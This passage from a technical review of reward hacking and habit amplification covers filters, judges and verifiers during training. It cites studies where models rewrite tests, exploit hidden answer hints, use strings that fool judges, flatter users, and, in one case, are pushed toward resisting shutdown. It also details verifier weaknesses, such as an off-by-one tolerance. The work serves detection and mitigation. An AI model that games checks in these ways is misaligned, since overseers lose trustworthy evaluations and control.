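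The result applies only to prompts where the model sometimes shows the habit and sometimes doesn't. A developer who filters all traces together should also report the pooled estimate, because differences between prompts then affect how often the habit appears in the training data. Under GRPO or a fixed quota per task, the within-prompt estimate is the relevant one. Traces from the same prompt can still differ in length, polish and many other ways besides the habit. Pairs of answers edited to differ only in the habit can help isolate its effect.

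### When the detector is wrong

If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the verdict and to true success, they make the FPR gap look smaller, and much smaller when the habit is rare. Suppose 1% of failed traces have the habit, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. Fewer than half of the failed traces it flags then have the habit. True FPRs of 30% with the habit and 20% without it would appear as about 25% and 20%, and detecting the gap would take about 1,200 failed traces of each kind instead of 290.

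When labelers judge whether a trace succeeded, they can reduce this problem by also recording whether the habit is actually present. They need to do this for unflagged traces too, since the detector may miss some forms of the habit.

If one model is both the detector and the source of gold labels, its detection and labeling errors may be correlated. For example, a fluent style might lead it to mark a trace as both confident and successful. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* describes the equivalent in epidemiology, where a single questionnaire measures both the exposure and the outcome. Correlated errors are an exception to the rule that non-differential errors make an effect look smaller. In an audit, they could create a false gap or hide a real one.

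### When the auditor has the same blind spot

Gold labels can also be wrong. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, only about half of the apparent false positives were programs with real bugs. Mistakes that the auditor shares with the filter are more dangerous, because the audit then counts the filter's errors as successes.

The uneven filter accepts 360 failures with the habit. The table shows what the audit would find if the auditor also mistook some of these for successes and labeled every other trace correctly:

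| Filter's errors on the habit that the auditor repeats | Apparent success rate with the habit | Estimated FPR₁ | False-positive term in the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 90% | +0.69 |
| Half | 56% | 82% | +0.35 |
| 90% | 85% | 47% | +0.07 |
| All | 92% | 0% | 0.00 |

In the last row, the acceptance ratio is still 1.93, but the split attributes almost all of the difference to real success, so the habit appears to spread because it works. Labeling more traces doesn't help, since the auditor would misjudge those too.

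Adding more judge models helps only a little, because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority's answer counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones under the formula Xin uses for groups of answers.

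All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if judges with the same error rates had erred independently. Their unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. People often disagree about such questions, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings, but Kohli found that differences in human disagreement explained only a small part of the gap.

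Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Frontier judges' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five open models to a panel of six frontier judges doubled the panel's independent information, but raised its majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

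These correlations show that agreement between a filter and an auditor is weak evidence of correctness. Because they cover errors of every kind, they don't show whether the two share a bias toward a particular habit.

An auditor and a filter can also share a blind spot because they follow the same instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a medical model trained with a strong judge that applied a written list of criteria. Frontier judges using the same list preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class working without the list preferred the original on 78.4%. An auditor who reused the filter's criteria would have missed this disagreement, however capable they were.

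Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find mistakes that judges share. In a habit audit, these labels are most useful for traces with the habit that both the filter and the auditor accepted. Careful experts with the time and tools to verify each result can check 50 of these traces. In the table's last row, 360 of the 450 traces in this group are failures, so the experts would find the problem almost immediately.

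### What a comparison without gold labels can show

A developer can measure selection for a habit without gold labels by running the detector on the traces before and after filtering. Dividing the habit's odds after filtering by its odds before filtering gives the acceptance ratio. This comparison takes little effort to repeat for many habits, so a developer can save gold labels for the ones with unusual ratios.

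Such a comparison can't show whether a change comes from real success or from errors. A ratio near one doesn't rule out errors tied to the habit either. In the earlier example, the FPR was 40% with the habit and 10% without it, but the habit's frequency stayed the same because the filter's bias offset the habit's failures.

Filtering could favor the habit on harder tasks, where traces without it succeed less often. So a developer who has other reasons to suspect a habit should audit it even when its frequency hasn't changed.

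### Repeating the audit each round

The developer should repeat the audit with new labels after every round, because each new model produces different traces and the FPR can rise even if the filter stays the same. The habit can also change, for example when a model gets better at rewriting tests.

Later audits may need less searching. In the table of repeated rounds, the habit reaches 42% of traces after the fourth round, so a random sample would contain plenty of examples. The detector may need an update by then, because a definition written for the habit's original form can miss newer versions.

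In reinforcement learning, the model changes continuously, so a developer has to choose how often to audit it. In an experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family regrades the model's answers to a separate set of prompts every 20 training steps. The experiment tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge rejects. *Rubric Dropout* treats a growing difference between the two judges' scores as the sign of a problem, on the grounds that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's scores by a constant.

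That argument fails if both judges favor the same habit. As the habit spread, each judge would overrate more answers, and both judges' scores could rise while true quality fell. So the trusted labels for traces that both judges accept also need to be renewed during training.

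## Estimating it by editing answers and searching for unknown habits

An audit of natural traces can show that a filter accepts failures with a habit more often than failures without it, but not whether the filter responds to the habit or to something that accompanies it. Suppose 80% of confident failures are neatly formatted, compared with 20% of hesitant ones, and a rater accepts 40% of neat failures and 10% of messy ones, regardless of tone. The FPR is then 34% for confident answers and 16% for hesitant ones. Comparing traces from the same prompt doesn't solve this if tone and formatting are also correlated within a prompt.

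The developer can test whether the rater responds to tone itself by editing an answer so that only its tone changes, then having the rater judge it again. In this example the verdict would stay the same, so the rater is not responding to tone.

Some habits allow an exact edit. If the model rewrote the test file in a trace, the developer can restore the original and rerun the tests. Changing the tone or length of an answer usually takes a language model, which tends to change other things as well.

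### Why one rewrite is not enough

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with this problem for reward models. They define the effect of a habit as

effect = mean of [R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

where R is the reward for an answer to prompt x, and y(1) and y(0) are versions of the same answer with and without the habit, identical in every other way. Only one version exists in the data, so they have GPT-4o write the other.

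In one test, they used a feature that should not matter, whether a movie review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to reviews that did. One garbled review beginning with "It" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

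RATE adds a second rewrite. GPT-4o changed the corrected review to begin with "It" again, and this version also scored −5.6. Both rewritten versions have clean spelling, so comparing them gives an effect of zero, which is correct. The full procedure is:

1. For an answer with the habit, ask the model to remove the habit and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to put the habit back into the rewritten answer.
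3. Subtract the score of the first rewrite from the score of the second.
4. For an answer without the habit, add the habit first and then remove it, and subtract the second score from the first.
5. Average the differences over all answers.

Reber and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the habit's effect. Fixing typos meets the first assumption because GPT-4o does it in both directions. Changing the tone might violate it, for example if the model adds a useful warning whenever it makes an answer hesitant and deletes it whenever it makes the answer confident. The difference in scores would then include the value of the warning.

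In the typo test, the estimates from natural reviews and from single rewrites got worse as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while RATE's stayed near zero. They also scored reviews with a sentiment classifier, which should respond little to length, and resampled the data to make long reviews increasingly positive. As they did so, the estimated effect of length grew when they compared natural reviews but stayed near zero with RATE. Rewriting about 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60.

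### The apparent preference for long answers

Reward models have a reputation for favoring long answers. When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than a comparison of natural answers suggested. They conclude that the reported bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. Comparing natural answers can also understate an effect, as it did for positive sentiment.

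NCSOFT built a reward model to remove several biases of an earlier one, including its preference for length. By RATE's corrected estimate, the new model improved less than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalize complex answers.

The length bias has not disappeared, however. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five strong reward models and still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite to create pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. Even with this correction, the models it tested preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs, though their preference for the version formatted as a list was much stronger, at 89.5%.

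### Which estimate to use for amplification

The total association, A₁ compared with A₀, is the right number for predicting the next round because the covariance identity includes every reason that traces with the habit pass more often, including other traits that tend to occur with it. In the opening example, confidence spreads along with neat formatting because the two tend to occur together. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a neutral gene spreads because it sits near a useful one.

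The causal effect is the right number for deciding what to fix. Getting the rater to ignore formatting would remove the 18-point gap, but training it to ignore tone would not change the gap, because it already ignores tone.

The causal effect also helps predict what happens when the association breaks. If the next model formats every answer neatly, the FPR becomes 40% for both confident and hesitant failures, and confidence stops growing. An association can also hide an effect. If raters like both confidence and length, but confident answers are usually short, the two effects may cancel and an audit will find no gap. If a model then learns to write long, confident answers, raters will score them higher than they scored answers with only one of those habits.

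The developer can measure the filter's errors in particular by editing traces that the gold labels mark as failures. The change in the acceptance rate is the habit's own contribution to the FPR gap. Labelers need to check a sample of the edited traces to make sure the edit hasn't turned failures into successes. The experiment measures only the filter, and Reber and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity carries over to a model trained on its scores.

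### Testing verifiers with answers of known correctness

A developer can test an automatic answer checker by changing an answer's form but not its value, so that the right verdict is known in advance. This is an example of *metamorphic testing*, a software-testing technique that checks whether a program's outputs stay consistent when its inputs change in a known way. Researchers usually apply it to models, but Xin (2026) applies it to verifiers in *Where the Verifier Fails*.

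Xin took 4,990 reference answers to math problems, 2,000 of them synthetic, and applied 43 transformations. Some preserve the meaning, such as adding a period or writing a fraction another way, so if a verifier rejects one of these variants, the rejection is a false negative. Others change the meaning, such as adding one to a number, so accepting one of those variants is a false positive. Neither case needs a human label. Running four verifiers on the variants produced 307,420 verdicts.

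| Verifier | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50%) |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic checks | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced forms (52%) |
| math-verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

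These figures cover only the forms each verifier is supposed to handle, and Xin had to decide case by case which forms those were. The two math-verify rows are the same library with different settings, which gave different verdicts on half of the equivalent pairs.

Many of these errors are correlated with a habit. When Xin changed only the whitespace or punctuation of a correct answer, the default math-verify setting rejected 37.2% of the variants and the string normalizer rejected 4.4%. If 20% of a model's correct answers have such a form, and the verifier rejects 37.2% of those but accepts all the other correct answers, the form's share falls to 13.6% of the accepted correct answers. This drop does no harm if the form is only a final period.

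The cascade also accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the value was smaller. Its numeric check allows a relative error of 0.01%, which is 1 for a correct value of 10,000. The overall acceptance rate for these wrong answers was 16%, which doesn't show this boundary. A model that approximates large numbers could regularly pass this verifier.

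Such a test shows that a particular error exists, but not how often it occurs in training, because models don't produce all the variants equally often. A developer can estimate how often each form appears by counting the forms in the model's own outputs. The test also misses any error outside the chosen transformations. For example, it changes only the form of the final answer, so it can't detect Gupta and Joshi's case of a correct answer reached through flawed steps. Xin ran no training experiments, so the effect of these errors on a model is an inference.

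Helff and colleagues also used a metamorphic test when they renamed trains to catch lists of names, but their test changes the task instead of the answer.

Developers can also search for errors without choosing the transformations one by one. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends *fuzzing* the verifier before training starts, which means feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. In its experiments on math, tool calls and code, realistic bugs let whole regions of wrong answers pass, and optimization reached those regions. It also recommends running a permissive and a strict version of the verifier side by side and reading the cases where they disagree, which can reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test for.

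### Finding habits nobody has named

Raters have no specification to fuzz, and a developer may not know which habits to edit. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use three steps to search preference data for features without listing candidates in advance.

Movva and colleagues first turn both answers in each pair into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then expresses the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers. Another model uses only that description to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature if the labels match its activity better than chance. Finally, a logistic regression estimates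 how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

They applied the method to seven datasets. These are some of the features it found:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
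| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

In predicting raters' choices, the features improved on chance by about two thirds as much as a trained reward model did, so they miss part of what raters respond to. Movva and colleagues also say that the features may not cause the choices, but that a model can learn them anyway. The relevant quantity is therefore again the total association between the features and the choices.

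A developer could run the same search on accepted and rejected traces. It would probably work better for conversation than for code, because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. Movva and colleagues removed math and coding questions partly for this reason. The search also can't find a preference for something that never varies.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and grouped features that tend to be active together. They looked for groups that differed between the chosen and rejected answers in Dolci, a public preference dataset, and then trained the model on Dolci with DPO to check the predictions they had made from those groups.

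When Bhalla and colleagues searched by the content of the answers, the predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.9). When they searched within particular kinds of prompts, the figure was 58%, partly because some of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The search correctly predicted that training on Dolci would weaken refusals of harmful requests. It also found narrower habits, such as going along with users' speculative physics and adding links (nearly all invented) to answers on sensitive topics, and these became more common after training. The correlation is strong evidence for the method on this model and dataset, but it was measured on prompts from Dolci, so it may be weaker on other prompts.

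*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool that searches a trained model for unintended behaviors and another that traces them to the training data. The paper reports that some models reject true facts when a question has a particular format, because the data happened to link that format with a certain kind of answer. Since this approach needs a trained model, it can explain a habit but not prevent its first appearance.

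### From a found feature to a shown error

A search over many features will find some by chance. If a developer tests 1,000 features that have no effect, about 50 will pass the usual 5% significance threshold. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which Movva and colleagues do when they check their feature descriptions. The correction raises the number of labels needed. For an FPR of 30% with a habit and 20% without it, at 80% power, the requirements are:

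| Features tested | Failed traces needed of each kind |
|---|---|
| 1 | 290 |
| 10 | 490 |
| 32 | 590 |
| 1,000 | 890 |

A developer can limit the number of tests by searching with the filter's verdicts and getting gold labels only for the ten strongest candidates. The labeled traces should not come from the search, because the largest gaps found in a search are partly due to chance and usually shrink in new data.

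Bhalla and colleagues use a lighter check. They split the data in half and keep a feature only if its effect has the same sign in both halves. A feature with no effect passes half the time, so the check is useful mainly alongside their ranking by effect size.

A feature that passes these tests may still be a real merit rather than an error. For example, giving a direct, on-topic answer raised the win rate by 36 points in the Community Alignment data.

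The sustainability result is harder to interpret. About 75% of the annotators described themselves as center or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts, so the annotators were probably right to prefer the other answers. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic everywhere, which would be an error on prompts where it matters.

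To find candidate biases, *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's preferences and keeps those that appear unrelated to the substance of the answer. This is a reasonable way to shorten the list, but it relies on someone's judgment of what counts as substance.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the models' choices with people's. For each of their five features, they showed 100 edited pairs to three people and took the majority's choice. Across all features, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models disagreed about 15% of the time on lists, but more than half the time on vague wording and on jargon. The preference for lists was very strong, yet people mostly shared it, so the size of a preference is a poor guide to whether it is a mistake. Language models used as evaluators chose the flattering version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while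 people chose it in about 50% and reward models were close to that rate.

A majority vote of human raters is not a gold label, because people may share a model's bias toward lists even when a list makes a wrong answer look better organized. Establishing a false-positive bias requires a stricter experiment, in which the developer adds the feature to answers known to be wrong and counts how many more of them pass.

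### Predicting a model's behavior from its data

Even a complete list of the habits in a training set may not show how a model trained on it will behave. The Countdown-Code models rarely hacked after fine-tuning on a few hacks, then hacked heavily during reinforcement learning. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Several groups have therefore tried to predict such effects before training.

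Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, average a model's internal activity over the training examples. They add that average to its activity while it answers test questions, which imitates the effect of training at about a fifth of the computing cost. They tried this on data that looked harmless but gave a model a preference for a particular animal, person or place. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one as its favorite:

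| Favorite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in three of four cases, but badly underestimated its size for Reagan. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, which a developer could not identify before training. Keyword searches and asking GPT-4o to read the data found nothing.

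In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of more than 5,000 questions about whether a given dataset would make a given model misbehave in a given way. Frontier models did poorly when asked directly. On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0%.

A more structured forecaster reached 69.7%. One model inspects the dataset, and another rates how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehavior. A logistic regression then combines these ratings with how often each kind of misbehavior usually appears and how prone the model was to it before training. Given one case where misbehavior rose and one where it did not, the forecaster ranked the first higher about 80% of the time. It was tested on models and datasets it had not seen, which makes the result more convincing.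 However, Chen and colleagues measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently in open conversation.

People also find this difficult. Ye and colleagues used automated search to create 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but have side effects, and asked 21 machine learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of them. The participants chose a behavior that the dataset caused in 63% of trials, against 50% for random guessing, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score overstates its skill, because 67% of the datasets made models resist shutdown and it often gave that answer. When only the effect that each dataset was built to produce counted as correct, the participants scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, against 12.5% for guessing.

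Ye and colleagues chose these datasets partly because they were hard to predict, so ordinary training data may be easier. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on reading accepted traces, however carefully. A developer who filters traces also has the rejected ones, which none of these forecasters used. Comparing accepted and rejected traces might improve the predictions, because it would separate what the filter selected from what the model was already doing.

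## Whether removing the correlation stops the amplification

If correlated errors make a habit spread, removing the correlation should stop the spread even if the filter still makes mistakes. A filter that makes no mistakes should never spread a habit that leads to failure. Interventions can test both predictions.

In Countdown-Code, removing the accepted hacks kept hacking near zero. But that removed the errors altogether, so the result can't separate the effect of the errors' correlation from the effect of their number. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that hack monitors with random errors matched or beat real monitors of similar accuracy.

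### Correcting rewards with known error rates

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can adjust the rewards so that its mistakes cancel out on average. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive such a correction from one false-positive rate and one false-negative rate. El Mansouri and colleagues use a correction of this kind too. If a is 1 for an accepted trace and 0 for a rejected one,

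corrected reward = (a − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, an accepted trace earns 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125. True successes then earn 1 on average and true failures earn 0, just as they would under a perfect verifier.

The correction can help when a verifier often rejects correct answers. El Mansouri and colleagues trained a small Llama model on grade-school math with a reward model that accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. Correcting the rewards raised the Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%.

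However, a single pair of error rates can't remove a bias toward a habit. Every trace gets the same adjustment, so the gap in average reward between traces with and without the habit becomes (A₁ − A₀)/J. If J is positive, the gap keeps its sign and gets larger. For the uneven filter in the earlier example, it grows from 0.43 to 0.54. In Dr. GRPO, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues also change the divisor.

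Their method of estimating the false positive rate could also miss a habit. They made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs, and these altered answers may not show the habits that appear in a model's own failures. Gupta and Joshi report that a version of the correction by Cai and colleagues failed when the incorrect answer keys matched the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. They also note that nobody had tested either group's method on false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

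Removing the bias requires separate rates for traces with and without the habit. With h as the group a trace belongs to,

corrected reward = (a − FPRₕ)/(TPRₕ − FPRₕ)

Suppose a filter accepts 50% of failures with the habit and 10% of other failures, and the TPR is 90% in both groups. As before, 5% of traces have the habit:

| | With the habit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 50% |
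| Acceptance rate | 58% | 50% |
| Average reward, corrected with one pair of rates | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Average reward, corrected with rates for each group | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With rates for each group, the average rewards match the true success rates, so training discourages the habit instead of favoring it. The developer needs an audit to estimate the four rates and a detector to sort every training trace into the right group.

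This method fails for the original uneven filter. Its TPR and FPR are both 90% for traces with the habit, so the formula divides by zero. No adjustment can fix this, because the filter's verdict on those traces carries no information about whether they succeeded. An audit that wrongly put the FPR at 88% would hide the problem. Accepted traces with the habit would then get a reward of 6 and rejected ones −44, for an average of 1, as if every trace with the habit had succeeded.

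More training doesn't help either, because J is zero for these traces, and Rad and colleagues advise that extra computation can't fix that.

When fine-tuning on accepted samples, the developer could randomly discard accepted traces with the habit until their share matched what a perfect filter would produce, about 2.1%. That would leave 93 of the 450, but about 75 of the 93 would still be failures, so the model would still learn the habit mostly from bad examples.

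### A new check for traces with the habit

A second check can supply the missing information, and it needs to cover only the accepted traces with the habit. In the example, a perfect check of those 450 traces would keep only the 90 real successes and reduce the habit's share from 5% to 2.0%. If the developer instead used the perfect check on randomly chosen traces and the filter on the rest, the habit's share would still grow unless the check covered at least about 59% of all traces, or 5,900 out of 10,000.

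Occasionally using a perfect verifier gave similar results in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. According to Gupta and Joshi, when it was used on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. It had to be used on every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

Repairing the judge can also stop the amplification. Gupta and Joshi describe a follow-up to the earlier math experiment in which half the training runs collapsed. Researchers fine-tuned the judge to reject the short strings that had fooled it, which cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and eliminated all eight collapses across two datasets. This is good evidence that the judge's errors caused the collapses, although the repair reduced the number of errors as well as their correlation with the habit. A new search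 still found strings that fooled the repaired judges 9 to 31% of the time.

A developer can also leave the verifier alone and give less credit to traces that appear to have the habit. Wu and Tang found a direction in their model's internal activity that tracked hacking, and they reduced the advantage of answers that scored high on it. Hacking fell from 99.9% of answers to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, even though the verifier still accepted hacks.

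### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

Shapira and colleagues work out how large such a penalty has to be for flattery. They consider all models that agree with a user's mistake no more often than the original model did. Their Theorem 6 identifies the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would produce. Developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with the mistake:

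λ = max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)}

m₁ is the average weight, exp(r/β), of agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average weight of correcting answers. If training would not increase agreement, the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty returns agreement to exactly its original level.

In the earlier example with mild and absurd flattery, training at β = 1 raised agreement from 50% to 65%. The smallest penalty that would prevent this increase is about 0.63. A developer who looked only at average rewards would have set no penalty, because agreeing answers scored 0.24 points lower on average.

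The penalty limits amplification without removing the bias behind it. In the two-filter example, it would hold the habit at 5% of traces, while a perfect filter would reduce it to 2.1%. The penalty also doesn't change which agreeing answers get higher rewards, so mild flattery would still replace absurd flattery.

The formula needs a separate penalty for each prompt, which is impractical at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that prevents amplification on average. They did not test either version in training. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced flattery under best-of-N selection.

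Both versions depend on a reliable detector of agreement. The developer also has to know when the user is wrong, since agreeing with a correct user is not a fault. Agreement can be hard to detect when an answer only hints at it or frames the facts selectively. Suppose the detector misses a fifth of the mild flattery in the example. With the same penalty, total agreement rises to 54%, and the undetected kind grows from 8% of all answers to 17%. The detector's errors are now correlated with the habit of agreeing indirectly, and training amplifies that habit.

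### Screening traces by their gradients

Some shortcuts leave no clear sign in the text. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B math problems with the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. The model learned to use this hint while writing solutions that looked ordinary. A verifier that checks the final answer accepts such a trace, but the model often fails once the hint is removed.

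Their method, GRIFT, looks at each trace's gradient, the direction in which training on that trace would push the model's parameters:

1. Choose the five layers that change the model's internal activity the most, and add a small set of trainable parameters to each.
2. Compute the gradient of each trace for those parameters, and compress it into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint.
3. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
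4. Have an expert read 16 traces from the center of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacks. A strong language model played the expert in the experiments.
5. Score every trace by its distance from the two centers.

Wang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new answers, and kept the correct ones. They then fine-tuned the model on a subset chosen at random, by GRIFT, or by TRACE, an older method that measures how early in a solution the model can give the accepted answer. In math and code, an answer counted as truly correct only if it stayed correct when a wrong hint replaced the right one. The third task was a set of logic questions with a few answer choices, which a model can pass by guessing. For this task, the table gives ordinary test accuracy.

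| Training | Math, truly correct | Code, truly correct | Logic, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Reinforcement learning continued without screening | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Starting point for fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Random subset | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Subset chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Subset chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

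GRIFT did best on all three tasks. On code, training on a random subset of accepted traces made the model worse than before, while training on the GRIFT subset made it better. All the subsets passed the same verifier, so the difference came from which accepted traces were used for training, as the theory predicts.

Of the math traces that GRIFT selected, 88% passed the test with a wrong hint, compared with 71% for TRACE, so about one in eight of GRIFT's traces was still a hack. In Countdown-Code, a much smaller share of hacks was enough to start heavy hacking once reinforcement learning resumed. Wang and colleagues report results only after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the habit would return in the same way during later reinforcement learning. GRIFT also works less well when more than 90% of traces are hacks, because the clustering tends to produce more equally sized groups.

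### When fixing one bias strengthens another

Removing one correlation can leave others in place or strengthen them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on scores from a public reward model. A length penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
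|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that test and the answer length would have called the fix a success.

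Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. The covariance identity suggests a more direct explanation. Under weak optimization with a penalty of λ per unit of length ℓ, a habit's frequency changes by about

[Cov(h, r) − λCov(h, ℓ)]/β

If confident answers are shorter, Cov(h, ℓ) is negative and the length penalty itself rewards confidence. Cutting hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer. Lamparth and colleagues chose the penalty in advance instead of matching it to the reward model's measured bias, so it may have been larger than the bias it was meant to remove. The experiment therefore shows that a crude correction can create a new bias, but it doesn't show that a correction matched to the measured bias would do the same.

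A length penalty could also favor flattery. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. But in the training experiment, the penalty had no significant effect on flattery.

A fix can also pass an audit without working. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that adjusts reward scores for length. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all prompts. But within single prompts, four of the adjusted models tended to give shorter answers higher scores, and for three of those the correlation was larger in magnitude than before the adjustment. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one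 that matters.

They also prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of audit data can always distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the bias or overcorrects. Their proof uses four cases with identical audit data, including the true rewards, but different starting models, and training leads to a different outcome in each. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to compare models trained with and without the fix, and measure both true quality and other habits in their outputs. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had all of this evidence.

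### Hacking learned from traces without hacks

The second prediction, that a filter without errors should never spread a habit that leads to failure, does not always hold. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4o-mini hacked more after fine-tuning on traces that contained no hacks. Each task was a short coding problem with test cases in the prompt, one of them wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, it hacked 28% of the time.

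The researchers drew ten answers per problem, selected ones that were not hacks, and used a judge model to remove any remaining hacks. They also read many of the answers and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 samples. They then fine-tuned the model on these samples in two ways. Standard training kept the system prompt that encouraged hacking, while what they call *re-contextualized* training replaced it with a neutral prompt.

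On new problems of the same kind, standard training reduced hacking, as expected. Re-contextualized training increased it significantly above the original model's rate, by nearly as much as standard training on samples that were all hacks.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the samples from GPT-4o-mini. Re-contextualized training increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, it led to more hacking than standard training did.

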